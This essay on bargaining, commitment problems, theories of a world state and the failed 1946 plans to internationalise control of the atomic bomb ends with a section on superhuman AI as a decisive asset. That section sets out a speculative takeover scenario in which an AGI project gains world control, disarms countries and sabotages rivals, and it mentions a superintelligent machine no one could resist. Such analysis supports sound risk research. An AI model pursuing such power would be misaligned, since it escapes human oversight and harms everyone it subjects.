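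Two hypothetical countries, North and South, divide a revenue worth 1 every year. Each values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. If they fight, the winner takes all the revenue from then on, but the damage costs each side 0.1 every year. North would win a war this year with probability 0.7, but because South is arming, that probability falls to 0.3 from next year on.

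If North fights now, it can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a year, which is worth 6 today. South would like to buy peace, but the most it can hand over this year is the whole revenue, worth 1. From next year on, South could expect 0.6 a year from a war, so it will not settle for less, and North can get at most 0.4 a year, which is worth 3.6 today. The best peace South can credibly offer is therefore worth 4.6 to North, less than the 6 it expects from war, so North attacks.

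The war wastes 2 of the 10. A permanent division giving North 0.6 a year and South 0.4 would have left North as well off as fighting and given South a total of 4, twice what it can expect from a war this year. South would sign such a treaty. But next year a war would bring it 0.6 a year, against 0.4 under the treaty, so it would break the treaty, and North knows this. If a higher enforcer could have held South to the treaty, both could have had peace.

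Whether a shift in power causes a war depends on its speed as well as its size. If North's chance of winning a war fell from 0.7 to 0.3 in one year, the shift would cause a war, but it can pass peacefully if the chance falls by 0.1 a year over four years. South could let North take the whole revenue for those four years and 0.4 of it each year after that. This is worth just over 6 to North, slightly more than war, and South would not gain by fighting at any point.

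Sometimes the thing in dispute gives whoever holds it more power later. In 1642, Charles I and Parliament could have divided many things between them, but whoever commanded the army for Ireland could dictate terms afterwards, and a promise not to do so gave the other side little assurance.

### Loyalty, habit and mistakes

In these models, people compare gains and losses and choose whatever leaves them better off, but some people don't. In March 1783, American officers who had gone without pay talked of defying Congress, and George Washington persuaded them not to. As commander of the main American army, he might have taken far more than the peace offered him, but he resigned his commission that December and went home. Loyalty can also work against a constitution, as it did when Caesar's soldiers followed him against the Roman Republic.

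Habit can keep an arrangement going after the balance of strength behind it has gone. A clerk who has processed lawful orders for twenty years keeps processing them without first judging whether the government will survive. This gives a constitution time to recover from a bad ruler. But habit can also hide how weak the arrangement has become until somebody tests it, as Cleomenes did in Sparta, and it may lead the same clerk to carry out a usurper's orders if they come through the usual procedure.

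Mistakes about p mostly make peace less likely, because the people who attempt a seizure tend to be those who overestimate their chance of success. In the example with a share of 20, a party whose real chance is 0.3 should never try, since it would lose 5 on average. If it believes its chance is 0.6, it expects to gain 40 and tries. Tejero's fellow plotters told other officers that the King supported them. Rivals can also both be too optimistic, and then the shares they insist on may add up to more than there is to divide. In April 1861 many people in both North and South expected to win quickly, and Lincoln's first call for volunteers asked them to serve for three months.

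## Whether a world state is inevitable

In the two-country example, North attacks because no higher authority could make South keep a treaty. Hobbes thought that people who cannot trust one another should set up a sovereign over themselves. States cannot trust one another either, but he never proposed a sovereign over states.

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that kings live in the "posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers, spies among their neighbours and their eyes fixed on one another. He called this a posture of war. If war between individuals is a reason to have a government, war between governments seems to be a reason to have a world government.

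### Why Hobbes wanted no ruler over kings

Hobbes argued that even hostile kings protect the work of their own subjects. Where there is no government, he thought, nobody farms or builds, because nobody can expect to keep the results. But a farmer in a kingdom with hostile neighbours can still harvest his crops in most years.

The difference comes partly from the fact that states were much harder to destroy than people are to kill. Hobbes argued that even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining others who face the same danger. But in 1651 the Duke of Savoy could not have destroyed France overnight, and a state that saw an army coming usually had time to raise its own and find allies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on world government points out that Hobbes thought leagues between states were lawful and useful for as long as they lasted.

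But the same chapter contains an argument that could lead to a world ruler. Hobbes wrote that a man who fears others protects himself best by striking first and mastering everyone he can until no other power can endanger him. A frightened king has the same reason to conquer his neighbours, and then their neighbours. In Hobbes's day, distance and cost stopped such kings long before they ruled the world.

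The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau objected in 1756 that people had guarded against private wars only to start national ones "a thousand times more terrible". Better weapons have strengthened this objection. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whom Wendt follows on this point, compares older states to billiard balls and states facing nuclear missiles to eggs. If an enemy can destroy a country in an afternoon, its government can no longer protect its people, and by Hobbes's own reasoning they need a larger protector. Kavka pointed out, however, that states can deter one another in a way that individuals cannot, because a country's submarines can strike back after the country is destroyed, while a man killed in his sleep can't.

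States that would all be safer under a common power would still have to create it. Wendt notes that Hobbes's theory gives people a good reason to obey an existing sovereign but doesn't explain how people who distrust one another could set one up. Whoever disarms first is at the mercy of the others. The new sovereign's police would also be armed people with reasons to fear one another, and adding a higher power to protect them from one another restarts the regress of enforcers. Wendt concludes that fear alone can't make a world state inevitable.

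### What Wendt adds to fear

The other motive in Wendt's theory is a desire for recognition, an idea he takes from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. Recognising someone in this sense means accepting that they are an independent person with rights, whom nobody may harm without justification. It differs from admiration in that courts can enforce it, for example by stopping one person from enslaving another.

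Some people want recognition without giving it in return, as a slave owner does. Wendt thinks such arrangements fail in the long run. Slaves resist when they get the chance, and holding them down takes a lot of resources. Following Hegel, he adds that the master gets little satisfaction from the respect of someone he regards as worthless. He admits that unequal societies have lasted a long time, because people often put survival first, have learned to expect nothing better, or can't organise a revolt.

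Nations want recognition too, because people get much of their identity from the groups they belong to. Wendt regards every national border as a form of unequal recognition. A government normally has to justify itself to a court before it kills one of its citizens, but it can decide alone that certain foreigners are enemies and bomb them. So even a citizen of a fair democracy lacks full recognition as long as another government is free to make war on that democracy.

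Fear and recognition work together through the damage war does. Governments that can't trust one another look for better weapons, their rivals copy them, and war between equals becomes more destructive. Deudney had treated technology as an outside influence on states, but Wendt argues that rivalry between states produces the weapons that make that rivalry intolerable.

Wendt's world state would have a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised force. For it to form, states would have to stop seeing one another as physical threats, treat an attack on any of them as an attack on all, and accept binding decisions about the use of force from a common authority. In 2003 he thought the European Union was already close to a regional version. An empire that ruled the world by terror wouldn't qualify, because his definition requires subjects to accept the state's authority as rightful.

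### Five stages

Wendt expects the world to pass through four kinds of order without a common government before it reaches the fifth:

1. In a system of states, governments recognise no rights in one another. A strong state conquers a weak one, but the conquered people will eventually try to break away unless the conqueror treats them as equals. States of equal strength wear each other out until they agree to recognise each other.
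2. In a society of states, governments accept one another's right to exist but still fight limited wars, for example over a province. These wars become more expensive, and citizens whose nation is no longer at risk see less reason to die in them, so they press their leaders to stop.
3. In a world society, states settle their disputes peacefully, but none has promised to defend another. If a revolution brings an aggressive government to power somewhere, its neighbours may face it alone. A state with a peaceful neighbour therefore has a reason to defend it, since otherwise a hostile army could arrive at the border.
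4. Under collective security, every state defends every other. But members keep their sovereignty, so any of them may leave, rearm and decide once more that it may kill foreigners.
5. In a world state, a common authority can enforce everybody's recognition, and no member can withdraw it.

Wendt allows for setbacks, such as the Second World War, and for shortcuts. If the Axis powers had conquered the world, he argues, the conquered peoples would either have revolted and restored a world of many states, or won recognition as equals, which would have produced a world state early. In 2003 he guessed that a world state would arrive within a hundred years. In a 2014 lecture at Hiram College, published in 2015 as *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, he said it would take "100 or 200 years". He says the theory does not depend on the date.

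Wendt calls the move from collective security to a world state the most difficult step in his argument, and he gives three reasons why states would make it. Memories of earlier wars would discourage them from going back, much as memories of the world wars helped to unite Europe. States that sincerely accept a duty to defend one another would have no good reason to refuse a binding commitment. And he thinks recognition that depends on another's goodwill is closer to charity than to a right.

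The appeal to sincerity is the weakest of these. A man who intends to repay his brother may still refuse to sign a contract that lets a stranger seize his house. A state with no wish to attack its neighbours might likewise keep its right to leave because it distrusts the common authority.

Great powers also have more to lose than small ones. Wendt replied in 2003 that destructive weapons will spread to small states and to groups such as al-Qaeda, while middle-sized states combine into new great powers, until even the strongest country is safer under enforceable law. This is plausible for weapons that spread, but a government with a decisive asset that nobody could copy would not face this pressure. In the lecture, Wendt dismissed world conquest, arguing that the United States could not achieve it even as the only superpower, but that is evidence only about the weapons it had.

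### What "inevitable" means

Wendt calls his theory teleological, meaning that it explains a process partly by the end state towards which it develops. His example is a kitten, which becomes a cat without trying to. Its cells follow ordinary chemistry, but the organism as a whole limits what they can do, and development reaches the same result by many slightly different routes.

He denies that the future causes the present. Every step towards a world state would have ordinary causes, such as a treaty, a war or an election. He thinks the process has a direction because certain arrangements keep breaking down, while one would sustain itself if the world reached it. He compares this with Thomas Schelling's model of a white neighbourhood in which some families leave when the first black family moves in, others leave after the second, and so on. The neighbourhood ends up entirely black, even though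 hardly any of the white families objected to a mixed one and nobody intended or directed the result.

So the theory is compatible with ordinary causes, but a kitten grows up only if disease or an accident doesn't kill it. If the same holds for the world, a world state is inevitable only if nothing destroys the states first, and the weapons that are supposed to push them together might destroy them.

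Biologists also know what kittens become because they have watched many of them grow up. There is only one world, and by Wendt's account it hasn't finished developing. He admits this difficulty and suggests looking at computer simulations, the formation of existing states and the long decline in the number of independent communities. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that there were 600,000 such communities in 1000 BC, and there are fewer than 200 states now.

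That fall is striking, but the recent trend is upward. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mostly because empires broke up. Wendt thinks this supports his theory too, since colonies had to win recognition before they could freely join anything larger. He may be right about the colonies. But if both mergers and break-ups support the theory, it's hard to say what history would count against it, and followers of Hobbes had the same problem with Rome.

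### Human choice

Wendt helped found constructivism, the school of international relations which holds that states' interests and identities depend on shared ideas and can therefore change. His best-known slogan was that anarchy, the absence of a government over states, is what states make of it. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, the political scientist Vaughn Shannon (2005) argued that Wendt had abandoned that position by claiming a world state was inevitable.

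Shannon objected that, in Wendt's theory, people's struggles move the world from each stage to the next, yet nothing they choose can change where it ends up. He did not rule out a world state, but he thought that talk of inevitability distracted from the useful question of what people would have to do, and under what conditions, to make one possible.

Wendt had already argued in the 2003 article that people's choices would still matter if a world state were inevitable. He said that people choose the route and the speed, and remain responsible for any wars on the way. Governments in a world state would lose the freedom to make war alone, but they could do things together that rivals can't. He also advised states to join early and negotiate good terms, which would be pointless if their choices had no effect. He conceded that belief in an inevitable future can serve as an excuse for forcing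 history along, as it did for the Nazis and the Bolsheviks.

This defence shows that people still have plenty to decide under the theory. But the last step depends on how the citizens of safe and powerful countries feel about their unused right to make war. Wendt expects them to find it hypocritical and give it up. They might just as easily leave it in place for centuries, as the British have done with the monarch's power to refuse assent to a law, last used in 1708. Wendt's argument is weakest at this step, so Shannon's question about conditions matters most here.

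### Does everyone want equal recognition?

The political theorist Timothy Burns spoke against Wendt at Hiram College. In *What's Wrong With a World State*, Burns (2015) said the evidence did not support the claim that a world state is inevitable. He then focused on whether anyone should want one, but he also disputed Wendt's account of human motives.

Burns complained that scholars influenced by Hegel find a desire for recognition in everything people do, whatever reasons they give. He cited a 2005 speech in which Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, condemned democracy because it separates the state from religion. A man who fights for the rule of God's law may not want equal standing with unbelievers, in which case he would go on fighting after he got it. Wendt had already argued that such disruptions would count as crime in a world state. That is a reasonable description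 of a few thousand militants, but not of a large nation that rejects equality with others.

Burns also argued that people learn courage, honesty and the habit of governing themselves through attachments to family, religion and country. He expected a world state to fear such loyalties, because they divide people, and to leave only differences no more important than "flavors of ice cream". Wendt's world state seems to avoid this danger, since it would control only organised violence and leave schools, taxes and culture to each country.

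But Wendt's idea of a world state limited to questions of war is hard to reconcile with his claim that it will last only if it secures equal recognition for everyone. Suppose one member country denies women the vote. If the world state intervenes, it is no longer limited to questions of war. If it stays out, the women there still lack equal recognition, and by Wendt's own theory they will keep struggling for it. Burns exaggerated when he said that Wendt opposed killing even in self-defence, since Wendt asked only that decisions about force be collective. Burns's suspicion that a stable world state would have to intervene deeply in national life is better founded.

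### The Security Council as an embryo

In the same lecture, Wendt described the growing use of United Nations authorisation for war as the embryo of a world state, and mentioned the Gulf War, Bosnia and Libya. The UN Security Council has fifteen members, and any of the five permanent ones (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto a resolution on the use of force.

The UN Security Council authorised force in Libya in 2011. Over the next eleven years, Russia vetoed more than a dozen resolutions on the civil war in Syria, and in February 2022 it vetoed one condemning its invasion of Ukraine. *Power, Procedures and Periphery* explains that the Council's legal design prevents it from dealing with a threat when the main offender is a permanent member. Wendt had identified violence by great powers as the main problem that any arrangement short of a world state would leave unsolved.

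The veto is only part of the explanation. The Global Governance Forum (2024) notes that the United States and its allies did not need the Council's permission to fight for Ukraine, because Article 51 of the UN Charter allows states to help a victim of attack defend itself. They sent weapons and money but not troops, so the main thing missing was a willingness to treat an attack on one country as an attack on all, which Wendt's fourth stage requires. Wendt could call this a temporary setback, but by 2022 the Council had been moving in the wrong direction for about a decade.

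After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime (Resolution 1373). In 2004 it ordered them all to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from groups such as al-Qaeda (Resolution 1540). Some lawyers think these resolutions gave the Council the power to legislate for the world. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, rejects both this view and the idea that the Council is the legislature of a world government.

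### Kant's federation

Two centuries before Wendt, Kant expected war to push states together. In a 1784 essay, he wrote that the misery of war would drive them into a federation in which even the smallest could rely on a common power and common laws for its security. By *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he thought states would not accept a world republic. He settled for a voluntary federation without state-like power, along with republican government in every member country and a right for foreigners to visit without hostile treatment.

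The federation had no enforcer, so peace would depend on the republics themselves. Kant reasoned that a ruler can go to war very easily when his subjects have no say, but that war is much harder to start when the people who would suffer from it can refuse.

Kant preferred this arrangement to a single monarchy over all nations. He argued that laws lose their force as a government covers more territory, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" that first crushed people's capacity for good and then collapsed into anarchy. He was objecting to a universal monarch, and he never gave up the world republic as an ideal. Later liberals extended his objection to world government in general. The American philosopher John Rawls cited Kant when he wrote that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire full of civil strife.

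Wendt replies that India, with more than a billion people who speak hundreds of languages, has long been a democracy. He expects existing governments to join a world state gradually and by consent, and to insist on checks and balances. He also argues that today's states already hold despotic power over foreigners, who can't vote against a government that bombs them. India is a good reply to the claim that size alone makes freedom impossible. It is a weaker reply to Burns's objection that easier communication does not create a community. A national movement brought many Indians together before independence, and the world has had nothing similar.

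In the 2003 article Wendt also argued that a despotic world state couldn't be the final stage, because its subjects would go on struggling. This offers only limited reassurance, since he accepts that unequal orders can last for long periods, and a despotism of five hundred years would be consistent with his theory.

### Inevitable, necessary and desirable

Wendt, Kant and Burns partly answer different questions. Calling a world state inevitable means predicting that it will arise whatever anyone wants. Calling it necessary means that some problem, usually war, can't be solved without it. Calling it desirable means that people would be better off with it, or that justice demands it.

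Whether a world state is achievable is a separate question from whether it is desirable. Kant thought a world republic was ideal but out of reach. Burns thinks a world state would be a nightmare, and is realistic enough to be worth opposing. Rousseau thought a European federation would benefit everyone, but that only a revolution could create one, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages.

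The case that a world state is necessary rests on problems that cross borders. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), countries have become increasingly reluctant to deal with problems that no single state caused or can fix. That shows a need for cooperation, but states can cooperate without a world state. Deudney, whose work on weapons supports Wendt's theory, now rejects a world state and prefers a system in which states restrain one another through binding mutual obligations, with no ruler above them. Madison would have recognised the idea but asked what motive each state has to hold the others to their obligations.

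In 2003 Wendt mostly kept his prediction of a world state separate from his approval of one. By 2014 he thought that the prediction needed the moral argument. Supporters of democracy believe that those who hold power should answer to the people they affect, he said, yet Iraqis had no say over the American decision to invade their country. He added that a vote can't settle who belongs to a people, because somebody must first decide who may vote. He concluded that everyone on Earth should have a say in how to divide the world into communities, and that citizens of liberal democracies would eventually find any other position hypocritical.

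This fills a gap in the earlier theory but makes it easier to disprove. A world state now depends on liberal democracy spreading almost everywhere, and on its citizens concluding that their principles require a world state. In 2014 Wendt considered the spread basically complete in the richer countries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has since described serious democratic backsliding.

### A singleton need not be a government

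Bostrom's prediction is similar to Wendt's but requires much less. He suggests that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and points to the same long trend towards larger political units. A singleton must be able to control the main features of its territory, including taxation, and prevent threats to its supremacy. It does not have to be a government, and people do not have to accept it as rightful. Bostrom's examples include a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to resist.

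So the conqueror whose empire Wendt regards as unstable would be a singleton as soon as the last resistance ended. It might remain one, since Wendt's prediction of revolt assumes that rebels can get weapons and that repression is expensive. Conversely, a world state that relied on national armies might have everyone's consent and still not be a singleton, if one of those armies could defy it successfully.

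Either outcome would end rivalry between independent states but leave open how to limit the supreme body's power. In *Transnational Legal Order through Rule of Law*, the legal scholar Jeremy Farrall and the sociologist Terence Halliday observe that the Security Council already poses this problem, because its decisions bind every UN member but the Charter provides no clear means of tempering its power. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz expected a world government to pursue its own interests, as national governments do, at the expense of everyone else's freedom.

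The example of the three towns suggests one possible limit on the common authority. If member countries keep their armies, it could be strong enough to defeat any one of them but weaker than all of them together. It could then stop a single state from seceding, and a broad alliance could stop it from becoming a tyranny. Madison described the United States in much the same way when he compared the federal army with the militias of all the states. The balance would fail if the authority or any member acquired a decisive asset.

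Opponents of a world government would also lack a foreign country in which to gather an army, which many rebels have had. Henry Bolingbroke came back from France to depose Richard II, and William of Orange sailed from the Netherlands to drive out James II.

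## The failed attempt to share control of the atomic bomb

Governments have never tried to set up the world state that Wendt predicts, but in 1946 they discussed giving one international body control of the atomic bomb, the most powerful weapon in the world. The United States had dropped two on Japan the previous August, and no other country had any. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders declared that there was no adequate defence against the bomb and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. Two months later the United Nations set up a twelve-country Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls.

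The American proposal began with five consultants to the State Department. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government electricity producer. Another member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their plan and became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired the committee that had appointed the consultants.

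### Why inspectors were not enough

The consultants started with the obvious plan, a treaty that banned atomic bombs and sent inspectors to check that nobody was making them, and unanimously rejected it. Producing atomic power and making bombs involve much of the same work, so inspectors would have to make sure that nobody in a lawful plant was diverting material. A single plant for separating the kind of uranium used in bombs would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the meters. The consultants doubted that able scientists would want such a dreary job. They added that inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

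The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines, run every plant that could make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still have small research reactors and, later, power stations, using fuel that the Authority had treated to make it unsuitable for bombs. The plan relied on the fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium.

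Any uranium mine outside the Authority would have been a violation, whatever its owners said they were doing with the ore. This would have made the rule easier to enforce, just as a ban on all cars in a street is easier to enforce than a speed limit because a police officer only has to see a car. Such a rule would have been a public red line of the kind in Weingast's model.

### A balance of power inside a monopoly

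The Authority would have owned dangerous plants in many countries without being able to defend them. Barnard and his fellow consultants accepted that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token against the army of the country where a plant stood. They therefore wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles to keep a "strategic balance" among nations. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs. They also wanted to keep stockpiles small, so that a government would need a year or more after seizing a plant to make enough bombs to affect a war.

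The Authority would have had a legal monopoly, but the countries that hosted its plants would have kept one another in check. The monopoly would have removed the ordinary reasons for an arms race, since no government would have had a bomb programme for its neighbours to copy. The balance between host countries was a safeguard in case the monopoly broke down. A country would have gained less by seizing the plants on its territory, because its rivals would soon have done the same. The Authority didn't need to be stronger than its members, so the plan avoided the regress of enforcers.

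But this protection had limits. A seizure would have restarted the arms race that the Authority was meant to prevent, and a country with no plants would have needed allies that had some. The balance would also have existed only at the end of the process. At the beginning, all the large plants were in the United States, and the consultants admitted that other countries' only security against them was America's peaceful intentions or secret programmes of their own. They reassured American readers that the United States would still be ahead if the plan collapsed halfway, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to refuse it.

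### Baruch's changes

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the new commission. In his speech of 14 June 1946, which the website Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority and the distribution of its plants among nations. The consultants had left other nations to respond to a violation "alone or in concert", but Baruch wanted punishment to be certain. He listed five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and obstructing its work.

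Baruch also asked for an exception to the Security Council's rules so that no permanent member could veto a punishment for these offences. He estimated that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The consultants had thought a year would give other countries enough time to respond, but Baruch thought it left no time for a long debate about whether to respond.

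Baruch also proposed that the United States stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the Authority all its technical knowledge only after the control system was working and punishments were in place. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its whole stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

Baruch had added a higher enforcer to a plan designed to work without one. But the Security Council had no army. The historian Campbell Craig points out in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that only the United States could have supplied the inspectors and the forces to invade a violator. A majority of the Council could have voted to punish the United States, but nobody could have enforced the decision while the United States had the only bombs. During the transition, at least, the plan would have restrained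 the Soviet Union much more than the United States. The United States would have been in the position Holland held among the Dutch provinces.

### The Soviet reply

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a much shorter treaty. The parties would promise never to use or make atomic weapons, and would destroy all their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any bombs at the time. Within six months, each government would pass laws to punish violators. The draft provided for no inspectors, and it relied on each government to punish its own country's offenders, even though these might well be government ministers. The text is in a Soviet collection of disarmament proposals on the Marxists Internet Archive.

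The Soviet position on inspection later changed. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes an October 1946 letter in which Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any kind of verification. The next month, Joseph Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. In June 1947 the Soviet delegation proposed an International Control Commission with its own staff, which could enter any atomic plant and make special inspections when it suspected a violation. But governments would have kept their mines and plants, the arrangement the consultants had rejected. The commission could only recommend punishments to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

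In February 1947, at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko said the American plan would secure a monopoly for one country and indefinitely delay a ban on atomic weapons, which would have to wait until a huge control system was complete. He accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote. But he argued that ending the veto on punishments would break the Charter and assume that the great powers were the likely criminals. At the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), he called the proposed Authority a kind of international trust under American control.

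At the same meeting, he answered the complaint that a simple ban would not stop a country from cheating. Any treaty can be broken, he said, and governments still sign treaties. This argument is weaker for atomic bombs than for fishing rights. A country that discovers its neighbour overfishing has lost some fish and can retaliate, but a country that gave up its bombs and then discovered that its rival had kept some might be unable to retaliate at all. Craig quotes the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought even a "99% guarantee" against cheating would not be good enough. To illustrate with invented figures, if mutual disarmament is worth 1 to a country and being the only one disarmed is worth −1,000, a 1 per cent chance of being cheated makes disarming worth about −9 on average.

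Peter Kihss (1946) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune* that on 30 December 1946 the commission approved the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. He called the vote a triumph for the American plan. But the plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Department of Energy history, says the plan was a "dead letter" by early 1947, although debate continued into 1948.

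In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of American wartime science, predicted that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

### Who disarms first, and who enforces

The quarrel over who should disarm first was an example of the commitment problem. The Soviet proposal required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone had inspected a Soviet mine. The American proposal required the Soviet Union to admit mostly Western inspectors and stop its bomb project while the United States still had a stockpile. Each side would also have given up information it couldn't take back. The Soviet Union could have expelled the inspectors after learning American secrets, and American bomber crews could have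 used what the inspectors had learned about Soviet factories.

Baruch proposed to make the transition in stages, which could have kept each step small. But under the principles the commission approved, the commission itself would decide when each stage was complete, and ten of its twelve members had just voted for the American plan. Stalin could reasonably have expected it to accept American judgements about when to move on.

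The quarrel over enforcement was harder to settle in stages. If the permanent members kept the veto, any of them could break the treaty and then block its own punishment, but if they gave it up, the Soviet Union would be subject to a Security Council that usually outvoted it. The commission's report also noted that a grave violation might give other countries a right of self-defence. That would have let them act without the Council, but each country could then have decided for itself whether a violation had happened.

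Perhaps neither government wanted an agreement. Craig argues that Truman turned to Baruch to avoid blame for the failure of international control, and that there was no chance of Stalin accepting the plan. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center quotes Gromyko, who concluded forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. Gromyko's memory may have been unreliable after so long, but the crash programme supports his conclusion.

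This limits the lessons of the talks. They show that a sensible final arrangement is not enough when the stronger party insists on keeping its advantage until the end and the weaker party expects to catch up. But they don't show that the Authority would have failed among governments that wanted it to succeed, because nobody ever tried its balance of plants.

### Craig against Deudney

Craig calls one group of theorists "Weberian" because they think only a world state in Max Weber's sense can reliably prevent nuclear war. He includes himself, Wendt, Albert Einstein and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau. Morgenthau told a Senate subcommittee in 1957 that effective general disarmament was "tantamount to the establishment of a world government", but he thought the United States and the Soviet Union would never create one while they were competing for power. Since he rejected both surrender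 and a war of conquest, he could only recommend negotiation and patience.

Deudney wants states to restrain one another through strong arms control institutions, without a ruler above them. He calls this order "negarchy", as distinct from both anarchy and rule from above, and takes the early United States as a model. He fears that a world state could kill its own citizens with nobody outside to stop it. But he also argues that a world government would have no foreign enemies, so it would not need the large military apparatus that national governments have used against their own people.

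Craig objects that Deudney cannot avoid the question Stalin asked in 1946 about who would run the institutions. In an article with the political scientist John Ikenberry, Deudney hoped for a liberal world order and a larger American role in global institutions. Craig thinks Russia and China would see this as American rule and keep their weapons. The liberal states would then have to keep theirs too, so the world would be much as it is now. If every state did disarm, the institutions would still have to find hidden bombs, which are small, and stop anyone from building more. Craig concludes that this would require so much power that the institutions would become the world state Deudney wanted to avoid.

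In his 2008 essay *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, Craig had been more sympathetic, and used Deudney's point about foreign enemies to answer Kant's fear of a universal tyranny. In the later essay he still takes the danger of tyranny seriously, but he thinks it's better to accept the need for a world state and work out how to restrain it than to rely on an alternative that can't work. He concludes that the great powers, including the illiberal ones, must reach a compromise before a nuclear war, because afterwards it would be too late.

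Craig is right that getting rid of nuclear weapons for good would take a body that could find and stop a hidden programme. But his evidence from 1946 also counts against the world state he proposes. To give it a monopoly, the existing powers would have to hand over their weapons, and they would face the same quarrels about who goes first and who is in charge. Craig hopes that a shared fear of extinction would push them to compromise. Washington and Moscow had reason to feel that fear by 1962, when they came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, but they did not create a common government.

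An advantage of Deudney's approach is that states can begin with part of it. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to abolish a class of medium-range missiles. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's bases, without a higher authority forcing them to. But the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and no institution could make either country comply.

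Inspection has also worked better than Lilienthal's consultants expected, though less well than Deudney's argument requires. The International Atomic Energy Agency now checks plants that governments own and run. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but most of the others have kept their promise not to build them. North Korea accepted inspectors, then left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

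### Why the bomb did not settle who ruled

The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, yet it could not impose its will on the Soviet Union. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet troops blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin, which the Western powers then supplied by air for almost a year. The bomb could destroy a city, but governing one still took people to collect taxes, staff courts and identify rebels. The United States also had fewer than a dozen bombs in mid-1946, while the Soviet army was strong enough to threaten Western Europe. The talks therefore tested joint control only of a weapon that was not decisive in those years.

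A decisive asset could be easier or harder to share than the bomb was. A country that expects to keep its lead has less reason to offer a share. Bush and Conant wanted an international agreement because they expected the American lead to be short. But a country that can't hope to build its own has more reason to accept a share than Stalin had. Offers are therefore most likely when rivals can catch up, and those rivals have the least reason to accept.

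The 1946 plan also relied on helpful facts about uranium. Prospectors could find the ore, the Authority could put similar plants in many countries, and anyone who seized a plant would still need months to make a bomb. A government that seized a finished AI system from a joint project might be able to use it immediately.

In the end the two superpowers settled for deterring each other with the threat of retaliation, as Kavka described. This arrangement was self-enforcing and gave both sides the means and the motive to resist, as Madison wanted, but the rivals kept separate weapons and never shared control of them.

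Craig doubts that deterrence can last, because sooner or later a warning system may fail or a leader may panic. The decades without a nuclear war are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the risk of such a war had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting from 1949 to 2026 without one would have been about 46 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it would have been about 2 per cent. The long peace therefore makes the higher figure unlikely but is only weak evidence against the lower one.

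## Whether superhuman AI would be a decisive asset

The atomic bomb did not make the United States ruler of the world, because governing still required people and because the Soviet Union soon had a bomb of its own. Some researchers think superhuman AI would remove both obstacles. It might do the work of soldiers and officials, and it might improve so quickly that rivals would have no time to copy it.

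### How an AI project could become a government

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar set out the argument about speed in *AGI and World Government*, a short note they wrote for Forethought in January 2026. They think the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government without anybody planning it:

1. If engineers can make an AGI follow instructions reliably, somebody has to choose whose instructions it follows. By default, this will be the people who run the project.
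2. An AGI can do AI research, so it can help to build a better AI, which can do the research faster still. If this "intelligence explosion" goes far enough, the project soon has a superintelligence.
3. The project can then outdo everyone else in weapons, industry and strategy.
4. Unless somebody stops it quickly, it has a decisive strategic advantage.
5. So the people who run the project decide what happens to the rest of the world.

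MacAskill and Hadshar imagine such a project automating more than 99 per cent of the economy, rapidly raising an army, disarming other countries without bloodshed, and using sabotage, persuasion or force to stop rivals from building a superintelligence. They call this speculative. The project might give power back, for example by publishing the model weights, but only if it chose to. It would be a singleton in Bostrom's terms, but a world state in Wendt's sense only if the rest of the world came to accept its authority as rightful.

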